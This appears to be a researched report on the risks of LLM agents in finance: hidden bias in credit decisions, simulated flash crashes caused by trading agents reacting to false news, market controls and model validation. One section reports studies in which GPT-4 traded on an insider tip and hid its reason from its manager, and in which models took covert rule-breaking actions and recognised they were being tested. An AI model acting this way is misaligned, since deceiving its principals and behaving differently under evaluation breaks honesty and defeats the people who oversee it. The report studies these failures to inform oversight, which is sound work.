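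Claude Sonnet 4 reached opposite decisions on two applications that had the same finances but gave different religions for the applicant. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one answer and found that good credit outweighed it in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either answer, and an auditor who read the two explanations separately would probably find both reasonable. Across all the applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

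Results from other tests differ on the direction of bias. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Gemma 3 12B approved mortgages at the same rate for names associated with Black and White applicants. The studies used different models, prompts and signals of identity, any of which could explain the different results. A lender therefore has to test the model and prompt it uses. It cannot correct for a known bias by adding a few points to one group's ratings, because the bias may run the other way in its own system.

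Removing race, gender and religion from the prompt is a useful control outside the model, since the model cannot use information it never receives. The application may still have a formal tone or a name that suggests one of these attributes, and the lender may need to keep the applicant's own words to understand the request.

### Inside information and the recognition of tests

In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company that was pressing it for better results. The model received a confidential tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then consistently hid the real reason for the trade in reports to its manager, without having been instructed to deceive anyone.

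GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment shows that a model can behave this way but doesn't estimate how often current agents do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader set of tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, took covert actions in 13% of cases before training against this behaviour and 0.4% after.

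The researchers could not rule out that the trained model behaved better partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The models' intermediate text often showed that they suspected an evaluation. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common as it increased and more common as it decreased.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both the model and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These results come from general tests, not financial ones, and current models may be better at recognizing tests.

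The example fund's staff can reduce the problem by running the agent on live data while the gate records its orders without sending them. The agent then sees the same prompt as in real trading, apart from the results of its own orders. But the staff can't produce a crash this way, and the scenarios they most want to test look the most artificial.

### Which faults remain in stronger models

Mistakes about the account seem to become rare as models improve. Liu and colleagues ran a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, through the same four months and found no errors in its execution or its account figures at 96 trading points. If those points were independent, the true error rate would be below about 3%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also made no such errors in ten separate historical cases each. All of these models received correct records, however. A stronger model may copy a false holding from its records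 just as readily as a weaker one, and nobody has repeated the *TradeTrap* test on the newest models.

Agents still use evidence poorly. GPT-6 Sol had evidence gaps at 41 of its 96 trading points, GPT-6 Astra in two of its ten cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in five. A gate does not stop these trades, so the fund would have to check the agent's reasons against the sources.

Yan and colleagues found excessive concentration in disturbed runs, and Xue found it in undisturbed runs with a fairly recent model. Like acting before approval, it is easy to control from outside the model. Influences on credit decisions that the model doesn't mention can be only partly controlled this way. A lender can withhold some of the information and monitor approval rates, but neither step shows why the model refused a particular person.

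### What simulated markets leave out

Yan and colleagues charged no trading costs, and Liu and colleagues filled every permitted order immediately at the current price. Xue compared the returns of a rule-based agent, without a language model, trading the same three assets from 2021 to 2026 under two sets of assumptions. The agent gained 96.5% with near-perfect execution, but 13.6% with realistic costs, delays and partly filled orders. A profit in a simulator that leaves these out may therefore disappear in practice, even if the agent makes the same decisions.

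Replayed prices also do not respond to the agent's orders. This hardly matters for a $5,000 account. But if the $100 million fund sold its whole portfolio into a falling market, its sales could lower prices further and the agent might take the new fall as another reason to sell, a loop that a replay cannot produce.

The size of a simulated loss is a poor guide to the size of a real one, because brokers and investors react to real losses in ways that can limit or increase them. A broker would demand more collateral, and would probably have closed the procedural agent's short position long before its exposure averaged 6.5 times the account. Investors may withdraw their money after a bad week, forcing unplanned sales.

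Market conditions also change, and most of these tests cover between one month and one year. Xue divided the five years into overlapping two-year periods. In the first, the rule-based agent with risk limits lost 15.9%, while holding the assets lost 34.2%. Holding did better in each of the three later periods, so a fund that tested only on the first would have concluded that the agent was the better choice.

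## What happens when many agents meet the same shock?

When hundreds of agents read the same news and sell the same share, their orders push its price down. Tests that replay past prices leave out this effect.

### Ten permitted sales

Suppose ten funds like the example fund each own 400,000 shares of a retailer at $20, a holding of $8 million. A false report of fraud appears, and each of the ten agents proposes to sell 200,000 shares. Each order is worth $4 million, under the $5 million trade limit, so every fund's gate passes it. Assume every 200,000 shares sold lowers the price by $0.20.

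| | One fund sells | All ten sell at once |
|---|---|---|
| Final price | $19.80 | $18.00 |
| Average price received | $19.90 | $19.00 |
| Average loss per selling fund | $60,000 | $600,000 |

If agents at another ten funds then sell the same amount because the price has dropped by 10%, it falls to $16.

Every gate worked correctly, but each gate's limits apply to only one fund's account, while the price depends on everyone's combined orders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) writes the total as *Q* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*q*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the action of participant *i* and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is its trading capacity, and models the next price as a function of *Q*, the current price and market conditions.

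How large *Q* gets depends heavily on how alike the agents are. Suppose *N* agents place orders that each have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two agents' orders is *ρ*. The standard deviation of the total is

*σ* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*).

If each agent's net order has standard deviation *σ*, the combined order of 400 independent agents has standard deviation 20*σ*, because most purchases and sales cancel out. This rises to about 128*σ* if the correlation between agents is only 0.1, and to 400*σ* if the agents are identical. A market that copes well with independent mistakes may therefore fail when traders make the same ones, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out.

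Testing one fund cannot show how many agents it takes to start a crash. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own single-portfolio tests and suggests simulating a market in which the agents' orders move the price.

### Controls missing from published designs

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) ran such a simulation after auditing 15 academic designs for trading agents. Their framework, FARSIGHT, rates each design on four measures of behaviour in a market crisis and five of security against attackers. The designs received no credit on 39 of the 60 ratings for crisis behaviour and full credit on none.

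No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper combined a record of each news item's source with a requirement that a second source confirm it.

Seven of the designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells once the price falls to a set level) outside the model. The code for one of them, QuantAgent, contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes.

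All seven are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. Anyone who connects one to a real account would have to add the limits. A US broker's own checks under the Market Access Rule would still apply, but those checks are not required to stop an agent that is losing money.

The finding that risk limits are missing is better supported than the individual ratings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated the code in three runs, after seeing the ratings for the papers, and the runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The code was also searched for risk limits using fixed patterns. But when a language model rated the papers, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of judgments.

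### How three models reacted to false news

Wang and Saxena next tested how GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash manage a holding of 300 shares. Each model received each of 108 market snapshots three times. The snapshots gave recent prices and the profit or loss so far, and half also included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. The model had to answer each time with one order to buy, sell or hold.

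They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. A fake press release about Emulex, for example, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| False report | GPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounting investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from Associated Press's hacked account (2013) | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
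| Explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented report, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. GPT usually held after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and in 307 of 324 replies it noted that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time after the Emulex release, so its caution depends on how the false news is presented.

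Gemini's memory of the 2013 Associated Press hack affected how it responded to the hoax tweet. The original tweet named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, often because it recognised the hack. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. A model that recognises an old hoax may therefore still act on a new one.

Without news, the models behaved differently from one another. GPT never traded on price changes alone. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when a holding that was already losing money fell 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if the holding was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

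### From 400 decisions to a crash

The simulated market trades one stock with a true value of $100 a share. Value traders know this value and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below it. Each agent holds 300 shares, decides once every four minutes, and buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. Wang and Saxena ran the simulation 50 times for each setting and counted a fall to at least 5% below the true value as a flash crash. For comparison, US shares fell about 9% in the 2010 Flash Crash and recovered within the hour.

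In this market, the size of a price fall depends mainly on how quickly people sell. Selling 120,000 shares in ten minutes means selling 200 a second. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so they match this rate when the price has fallen by 200 / 80 = $2.50. That is a fall of 2.5%, close to the simulated 2.6%.

Four hundred agents together own the same 120,000 shares. The false headline reaches about 373 of them, and if they all sell within one four-minute cycle, about 467 shares are sold each second. That lowers the price by $5.83, which is already a flash crash. The simulated fall with DeepSeek's decisions was larger, 9.6% on average, probably because sales arrive in blocks of 300 shares and each block moves the price more once the market becomes volatile.

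With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. With 200, it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more, it did so in every run, whichever of the three models made the decisions. With 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings. An attacker could profit by selling the share short before posting the headline, without hacking any agent.

Agents can also worsen a price fall when there is no false news. A larger outside sale, of 220,000 shares in five minutes, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3% because the agents sold as their losses grew. With 400 Gemini agents, it fell by 10.8%. GPT agents had no effect on the fall.

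### Pausing, halting and selling

US exchanges already pause trading in a share when its price moves too fast. In the simulation, the price cannot move more than 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds. After the false headline, trading never paused in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price, which lowered the limits too.

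Wang and Saxena compared the pause with three controls that act on the agents themselves. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Hard limits cap each holding and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A confirmation rule makes agents ignore a headline until a second source reports it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

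| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Confirmation rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

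Hard limits alone still allowed a flash crash in 6% of headline runs, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. With both the halt and the limits, there were no crashes. But the halt also stopped trading in an hour with no shock, an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because the agents' own trades set it off.

A loss limit that sells the shares instead of stopping the agent can turn a shock into a crash. When Wang and Saxena used an ordinary stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales pushed the next ones. The example fund's managers might well add a stop-loss as a precaution, and for a single fund it could be sensible.

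The simulation makes halting look safer than it is, because the value traders always know what the share is worth and keep buying until the price returns to that value. Agents that halted did better than agents that sold even when the true value fell by 8%, but the value traders knew the new value then too. In a real scandal, nobody may know the true value for weeks, and a fund that stops its agent needs a person to decide whether to sell.

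### Which assumptions matter most

Wang and Saxena varied three features of the simulation that make a crash more likely: each agent sells its whole holding in one order, all agents wait the same time between decisions, and each agent copies one of three models. The table shows how often the false headline caused a flash crash when agents copied DeepSeek's decisions, or all three models' decisions in the mixed market.

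| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Timing matters most at 400 agents. When each agent ran on its own cycle, it took 600 agents to crash the market in nearly every run (97%). Real agents do not share a schedule, which counts against the main result, but some may still act at similar times. For example, Robinhood's customers can set up tasks that repeat every morning.

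Faster agents made matters worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the 17.3% fall became 35.9%.

The number of agents needed to crash the price also depends on the depth of the market. The simulated share is thinly traded, and a sale of about $12 million over ten minutes moves its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood had opened for outside agents. But each agent would need about $30,000 in the same share, and accounts that people open to try out an agent may hold much less. Enough of the agents would also have to react to the same false headline within minutes.

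The test was also narrow. The models received a snapshot and had to choose an order without being able to look for a second source. A live agent with a search tool might check first, though it might find ten websites repeating the same false report.

The simulation mostly used probabilities estimated from nine answers for each market state, and these could be unreliable. Wang and Saxena therefore also had GPT make 10,003 separate decisions as the simulated price changed. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, which makes the small samples a less serious concern.

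Other omitted factors could make a real crash worse. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, may withdraw when prices move too fast. In the mathematical model of *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), their participation drops suddenly once enough money follows price trends, and returns only after that money has shrunk well below the level that drove them out. In the same model, agents that follow the herd have short periods of stress themselves but lengthen the market's, so a fund's own results can mislead it.

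*Agentic Trading* treats simulations of this kind as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right for estimates of how many agents it takes to cause a crash. The evidence is stronger that an ordinary stop-loss can contribute to a crash, or that a five-minute average can miss one, because the mechanism is visible and does not depend on the exact number of agents.

### How alike are the models' decisions?

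Wang and Saxena cite two studies that measured the correlation more directly. Apte stress-tested market microstructure, the mechanics by which orders meet and set prices, and found that shared prompts concentrated the actions of LLM trading agents. In the other study, share-price predictions from eight LLMs moved together.

The most striking figure they cite comes from a prediction market, where participants bet on future events. Ten LLM forecasters were worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *ρ* between its errors, the usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* of them are worth is

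*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With *N* = 10, a result of 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, a group of any size would be worth at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent forecasters. A fund that asked ten similar models for a second opinion would gain very little, even if all ten agreed. But the figure describes one group of forecasters and may not apply to trading agents.

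Agreement can also be useful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with LLM traders, a market maker and noise traders, who trade without regard to value. As LLMs replaced the noise traders, the price moved closer to the true value with all three model families tested. The LLMs had accurate information and traded against the mispricing. Misleading information can reverse the effect. Wang and Saxena cite a simulated market in which LLM traders who read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

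Neither simulation shows whether LLMs herd more or less than people do. Noise traders are a low standard of comparison, and Wang and Saxena's market contains no human traders who respond to the news. In the Emulex hoax, long before LLMs existed, investors reacted to the same false report within minutes.

### Who can test a whole market?

A fund has little reason to be the only one that halts. If one of the ten funds in the first example keeps its shares while the other nine sell, the price still falls to $18.20. The fund is then down $720,000, more than the $600,000 it would have lost by selling with the others. Halting leaves the fund better off only if the price recovers, and the fund cannot know at the time whether it will. Brokers, exchanges or regulators would therefore have to impose a halt that protects everyone.

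In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the committee found neither body was running such tests for markets or cyberattacks, and that it criticised a "wait and see" approach.

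Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate one. The Bank was instead analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and core financial markets to inform its existing stress tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate the conditions in which trading agents might herd. She wrote that the evidence so far suggested firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the reply "to some extent".

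The simulation work became public in June as Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. LLM agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Researchers will compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and try out interventions, according to a BIS summary sheet also titled *Project Logos*. The BIS project page listed the project as ongoing at its last update, on 4 June.

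In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and whether agents' objectives could take public policy into account. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the trigger for such a switch needs as much testing as the switch itself, since the exchange pause in their simulation never started after the headline.

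In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information.

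To apply a simulation to a real share, a regulator would need to know how many agents trade it, which models and news feeds they use, how much each holds and when each acts. Small errors in this information could change the result. For example, when each of Wang and Saxena's agents kept its own cycle, a crash was unlikely with 400 agents and almost certain with 600.

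## Can anyone review such a system independently?

Somebody has to decide whether the proof about the example fund's gate and the results of its stress tests are good enough to let the agent trade. Banks give this job to model validators. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, divides validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness assesses whether the model's design suits its purpose. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

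The guidance does not apply to LLMs, but its three components are a useful checklist for what a reviewer can do with one. If the example fund rents its language model from a vendor, the fund's reviewer cannot see the model's parameters, does not know what data it was trained on, and cannot stop the vendor from replacing it.

### Judging a design without the plans

The validator of a conventional credit scorecard can read the whole model. If the formula subtracts five points for each missed payment, the validator can ask why it is five and examine the loans used to estimate that number. An LLM contains no such readable rule, so even its developer can't check it this way. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, but says the principles of validation still apply. Where a model's theory is hard to examine, it suggests using interpretability measures or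 comparing the model with others.

The reviewer can still examine the fund's own choices without the vendor's help. Payzun and colleagues count the choice of model, the retrieval design, the prompts and the rules for escalating a case to a person as parts of the design. They ask whether each part suits the task, which may favour a smaller model over the most advanced one. At the example fund, the reviewer might ask why the agent places orders instead of recommending them, why it takes figures from text when the same figures exist as filed data, and what it does when two sources disagree.

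Undisclosed training data causes two problems that the reviewer can only partly work around. The data may include the test questions, so the reviewer has to write new ones or use documents published after the model's release. It may also contain a great deal about large US companies and very little about small Spanish ones. The reviewer can look for the effects of this imbalance by comparing error rates between the two groups, but will find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for.

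If a model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a fund can keep the same version for as long as it likes and study its internal workings. But few developers of such models publish their full training data.

### Component tests, traces and replays

Testing the parts separately shows where the errors come from. Suppose the fund's retrieval software finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model reads the right figure from the right passage 95% of the time. If a wrong passage always leads to a wrong answer, the system answers correctly 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 95%, while a perfect model would raise it only to 90%. Although buying a newer model is easier, the fund should therefore work on retrieval first.

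For agents, Payzun and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Take a proposal to buy $3 million of the retailer's shares:

- A black-box test looks only at the request and the result. The order is within the limits and comes with a plausible reason, so it passes.
- A grey-box test adds some internal information, such as the retrieved passages. These turn out to come from last year's report.
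- A white-box test uses the full trace, a record of every tool call, input, result, retry and failure. It shows that the agent asked for the current price, got no reply, and went ahead with yesterday's.

They argue that the inner levels matter more as an agent gains more power over real systems. A trace of the agent's actions is more reliable than its stated reasons, but it doesn't show why the model chose "buy" over "hold".

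To find a cause, the reviewer can replay a logged decision with one part changed. Removing a part is called ablation. Payzun and colleagues list several versions of this method, including switching retrieval off, fixing the passages in the prompt, supplying prepared tool results and swapping the model. The reviewer can also dictate the correct sequence of tool calls, which separates errors in choosing tools from errors in using their results.

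Suppose the fund's reviewer collects 40 faulty decisions and replays each one under four conditions, with these invented results:

| Change in the replay | Faults that disappear |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 40 |
| Correct passages in the prompt | 28 of 40 |
| Correct tool results | 14 of 40 |
| A different model | 13 of 40 |

It is easy to forget the unchanged replay, but the same prompt can give different answers, so some faults disappear on a second run whatever the reviewer does. Without the first row, the reviewer would conclude that correct passages fixed 28 faults, when the real figure is about 20. Correct tool results fix about six, and a different model fixes about five. These numbers may overlap because a faulty decision can have more than one cause. A careful reviewer would replay each case several times.

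Independent review depends on the logs. Payzun and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, references to the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and data, tool calls, errors and any switch to a fallback. If the fund rents its model and the vendor withdraws the old version, even a perfect log only lets a reviewer read what the model did. The reviewer cannot run it again with one part changed, so the fund should replay serious faults soon after they happen.

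Nobody seems to have counted how many faults these methods find or miss in financial systems. Payzun and colleagues describe the methods from experience and list better ways to check traces as future research.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

Outcomes analysis is the strongest part of ordinary validation because it does not require anyone to understand the model. A bank that has used one scorecard for ten years can compare predicted and actual defaults, and the comparison will reveal a bad scorecard whatever its formula is.

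The method works only if the model stays in use longer than the outcomes take to arrive. Suppose a lender grants three-year loans and the vendor replaces the model every year. When the first loans mature, the lender will be starting on its fourth model.

Early results help less than one might hope. Suppose 2% of borrowers default in the first year under the old model, and the lender wants to know whether the new one has raised this to 3%. With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.02 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.03, the number of loans it needs under each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

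*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 3,800.

A large consumer lender grants that many loans in days, but still has to wait a year. A lender to mid-sized companies may never grant that many under one model.

Investment results are a worse test of such a system. Suppose the example fund's agent really does beat the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After *T* years, its expected lead is 2*T* points, with a standard deviation of 5√*T*. The expected lead reaches 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for significance, when *T* = (1.96 × 5/2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 24 years, which is longer than any language model will be in service.

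The fund could run past cases through each new model instead of waiting, but the model's training data may include what happened next. A lender also has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. An old model's record still provides some evidence about whatever has not changed, such as the gate, the retrieval software and the kinds of company the fund buys.

Reviewers are left with outcomes analysis of individual steps. Within a day, they can establish whether the agent fetched the latest report, copied the cash flow correctly, and passed an uncertain case to a person. Payzun and colleagues want each institution to define standards for such steps before it chooses any metric, including what counts as incomplete or unsafe and when a case needs a person. These checks are quick enough to keep up with new models, but they show only whether the agent followed a sound procedure. The reviewer still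 has to judge whether that procedure leads to good loans or investments.

SR 26-2 partly addresses the case where a bank needs a model before validation is complete. The Federal Reserve suggests informing the relevant people of the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The example fund could restrict every new model by starting it with $5 million of the $100 million. That limits the loss from a mistake, although a few months of trading with that amount will not show whether the agent can pick shares.

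### Monitoring a model that someone else changes

Monitoring is normally designed to detect changes in the world, such as a recession that causes an old scorecard to underestimate risk. If a firm uses a vendor's LLM, the model itself may change even when outside conditions have not.

When the fund knows about a change in advance, it can test the new version against a fixed set of cases. Payzun and colleagues recommend that the set include cases the old version handled acceptably, its known failures, and high-risk scenarios.

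The fund can then run the new version on live data without sending its orders, which engineers call shadow mode. The next step is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of the money. Both steps catch ordinary faults well, but the fund still has to repeat its stress tests.

Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. A reviewer can send the model the same 50 prompts every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. If a change by the vendor alters 5% of answers, the chance that at least one of the 50 differs is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. But answers also vary by chance and with the load on the vendor's servers. If one of the 50 differs on a typical day, the reviewer should suspect a change only after several differ at once or the number stays high for a week.

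Contracts can fill part of the gap. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the framework encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give notice of material changes, and whether the bank has sufficient rights to test, restrict or end its use of a vendor's system. A second article in the National Law Review notes that existing suppliers may add AI to a product or change its underlying model without any change to the contract.

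These rights cover only what the vendor itself knows. A bank might buy a credit assistant from a software company that rents the language model from a developer. An audit clause in the contract lets the bank inspect the assistant's prompts and test results, but not the developer's training data, which the software company has never seen. A small customer, such as a $100 million fund, may also have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

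### Competence, independence and the power to change things

Effective challenge requires reviewers with competence, independence and standing, and a rented model makes all three harder to satisfy together.

A competent review now requires knowing what a sensible credit decision looks like, working out how many test cases are enough, and recognising an attack hidden in a retrieved document. One person rarely has all these skills, so a review usually needs a team. The model's developers know the most about it, but they work for the vendor.

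The vendor's engineers have the information but also a strong interest in a good result, while the fund's reviewer has no stake in the vendor's sales but sees only what the vendor shows. The Federal Reserve asks for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank is organised. A separate department therefore does not guarantee independence. If its staff only read the vendor's own test report and check that it is complete, they are still relying on the vendor's opinion.

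Shared certification is one possible remedy. In October 2025 the American Bankers Association, a trade body, asked policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification programmes for AI suppliers, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). One team with access to a vendor's model and data could do work that hundreds of banks cannot each do themselves. Someone other than the vendor would need to pay the certifier, or the old conflict of interest would return. Each bank would still have to review its own documents, tools, prompts and approvals, because a certificate for the model would not cover them.

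Standing means the influence to bring about changes. The fund's reviewer can't order the vendor to retrain the model, but can seek changes at the fund, such as a lower trade limit, fewer tools for the agent, human approval for more orders, or a refusal to let the agent trade. Payzun and colleagues write that a validation can end in approval, conditional approval or rejection. Rejection is credible only if the fund can manage without the agent. If the managers have dismissed the analysts whose work it does, a reviewer who finds a serious fault may get only a promise to fix it months later.

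Of the three conditions, standing is the easiest for a fund to give its reviewer, because the fund can decide to grant it without any information from the vendor. The managers could agree beforehand to keep the agent off until the reviewer approves it, and prepare a manual process for that period. An outsider can check the arrangement by asking when a reviewer last stopped or restricted a system, and what happened next.

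### Language models as reviewers

A fund that produces hundreds of memos a month can't have experts read them all, and many firms use an LLM judge instead. Payzun and colleagues consider such judges necessary but not sufficient, and list 19 ways they go wrong. A judge may rate an answer higher because it comes first, is longer, cites references confidently (even ones that don't exist), or comes from the judge's own model family. Its scores can also change with the wording of its instructions.

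Some of these problems have simple remedies. The reviewer can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, use the same version of the judge throughout, and check the references separately. Most of the research behind the list dates from 2023 and 2024, so newer judges may be better on some points.

Similarity between the judge and the model it evaluates is harder to remove. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of different language models overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

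Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across developers. The study used general tests and a hiring task, so the figures may differ for credit memos.

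Blind spots shared by the judge and the agent can greatly weaken a review. Suppose 10 of every 100 memos contain a serious error. A judge that catches 80% of these flawed memos lets two through. If the judge shares the agent's blind spots and catches only 40%, it lets six through. It also rejects fewer memos, which makes the agent look better. Adding more judges does not help much when their errors are closely correlated, as with the ten forecasters that were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

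Financial tests give little reason to trust an LLM judge on its own. FinVerify's comparison judge accepted 63% of the wrong answers it was given, and an LLM's ratings of trading-agent designs differed from human experts' ratings on 53% of judgments.

Before relying on a judge, the fund should therefore compare it with experts on a sample of its own memos. Simple agreement can mislead here. If experts find 90% of memos acceptable, a judge that accepts every memo agrees with them 90% of the time and detects nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

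κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9 and κ is zero. For scores on a scale, Payzun and colleagues suggest a weighted version that counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. They also advise sending cases to an expert when judges disagree strongly, because an average of 1 and 5 looks like a mediocre memo when it may be a dangerous one.

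### How well do human approvers catch errors?

An approver who checks each order is part of the LLM decision system, and the independent reviewer has to test that person along with the retriever and the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene.

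The best evidence from lending is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on when to override the advice.

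Bias is especially hard to catch one case at a time, because each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. A wrong cash-flow figure is easier to detect if the approver opens the filing. There is little evidence on that kind of error in financial approvals. In the test of cloud access rules, people did far better with a plain-language summary of each rule, so the information approvers see may matter as much as the choice of approver.

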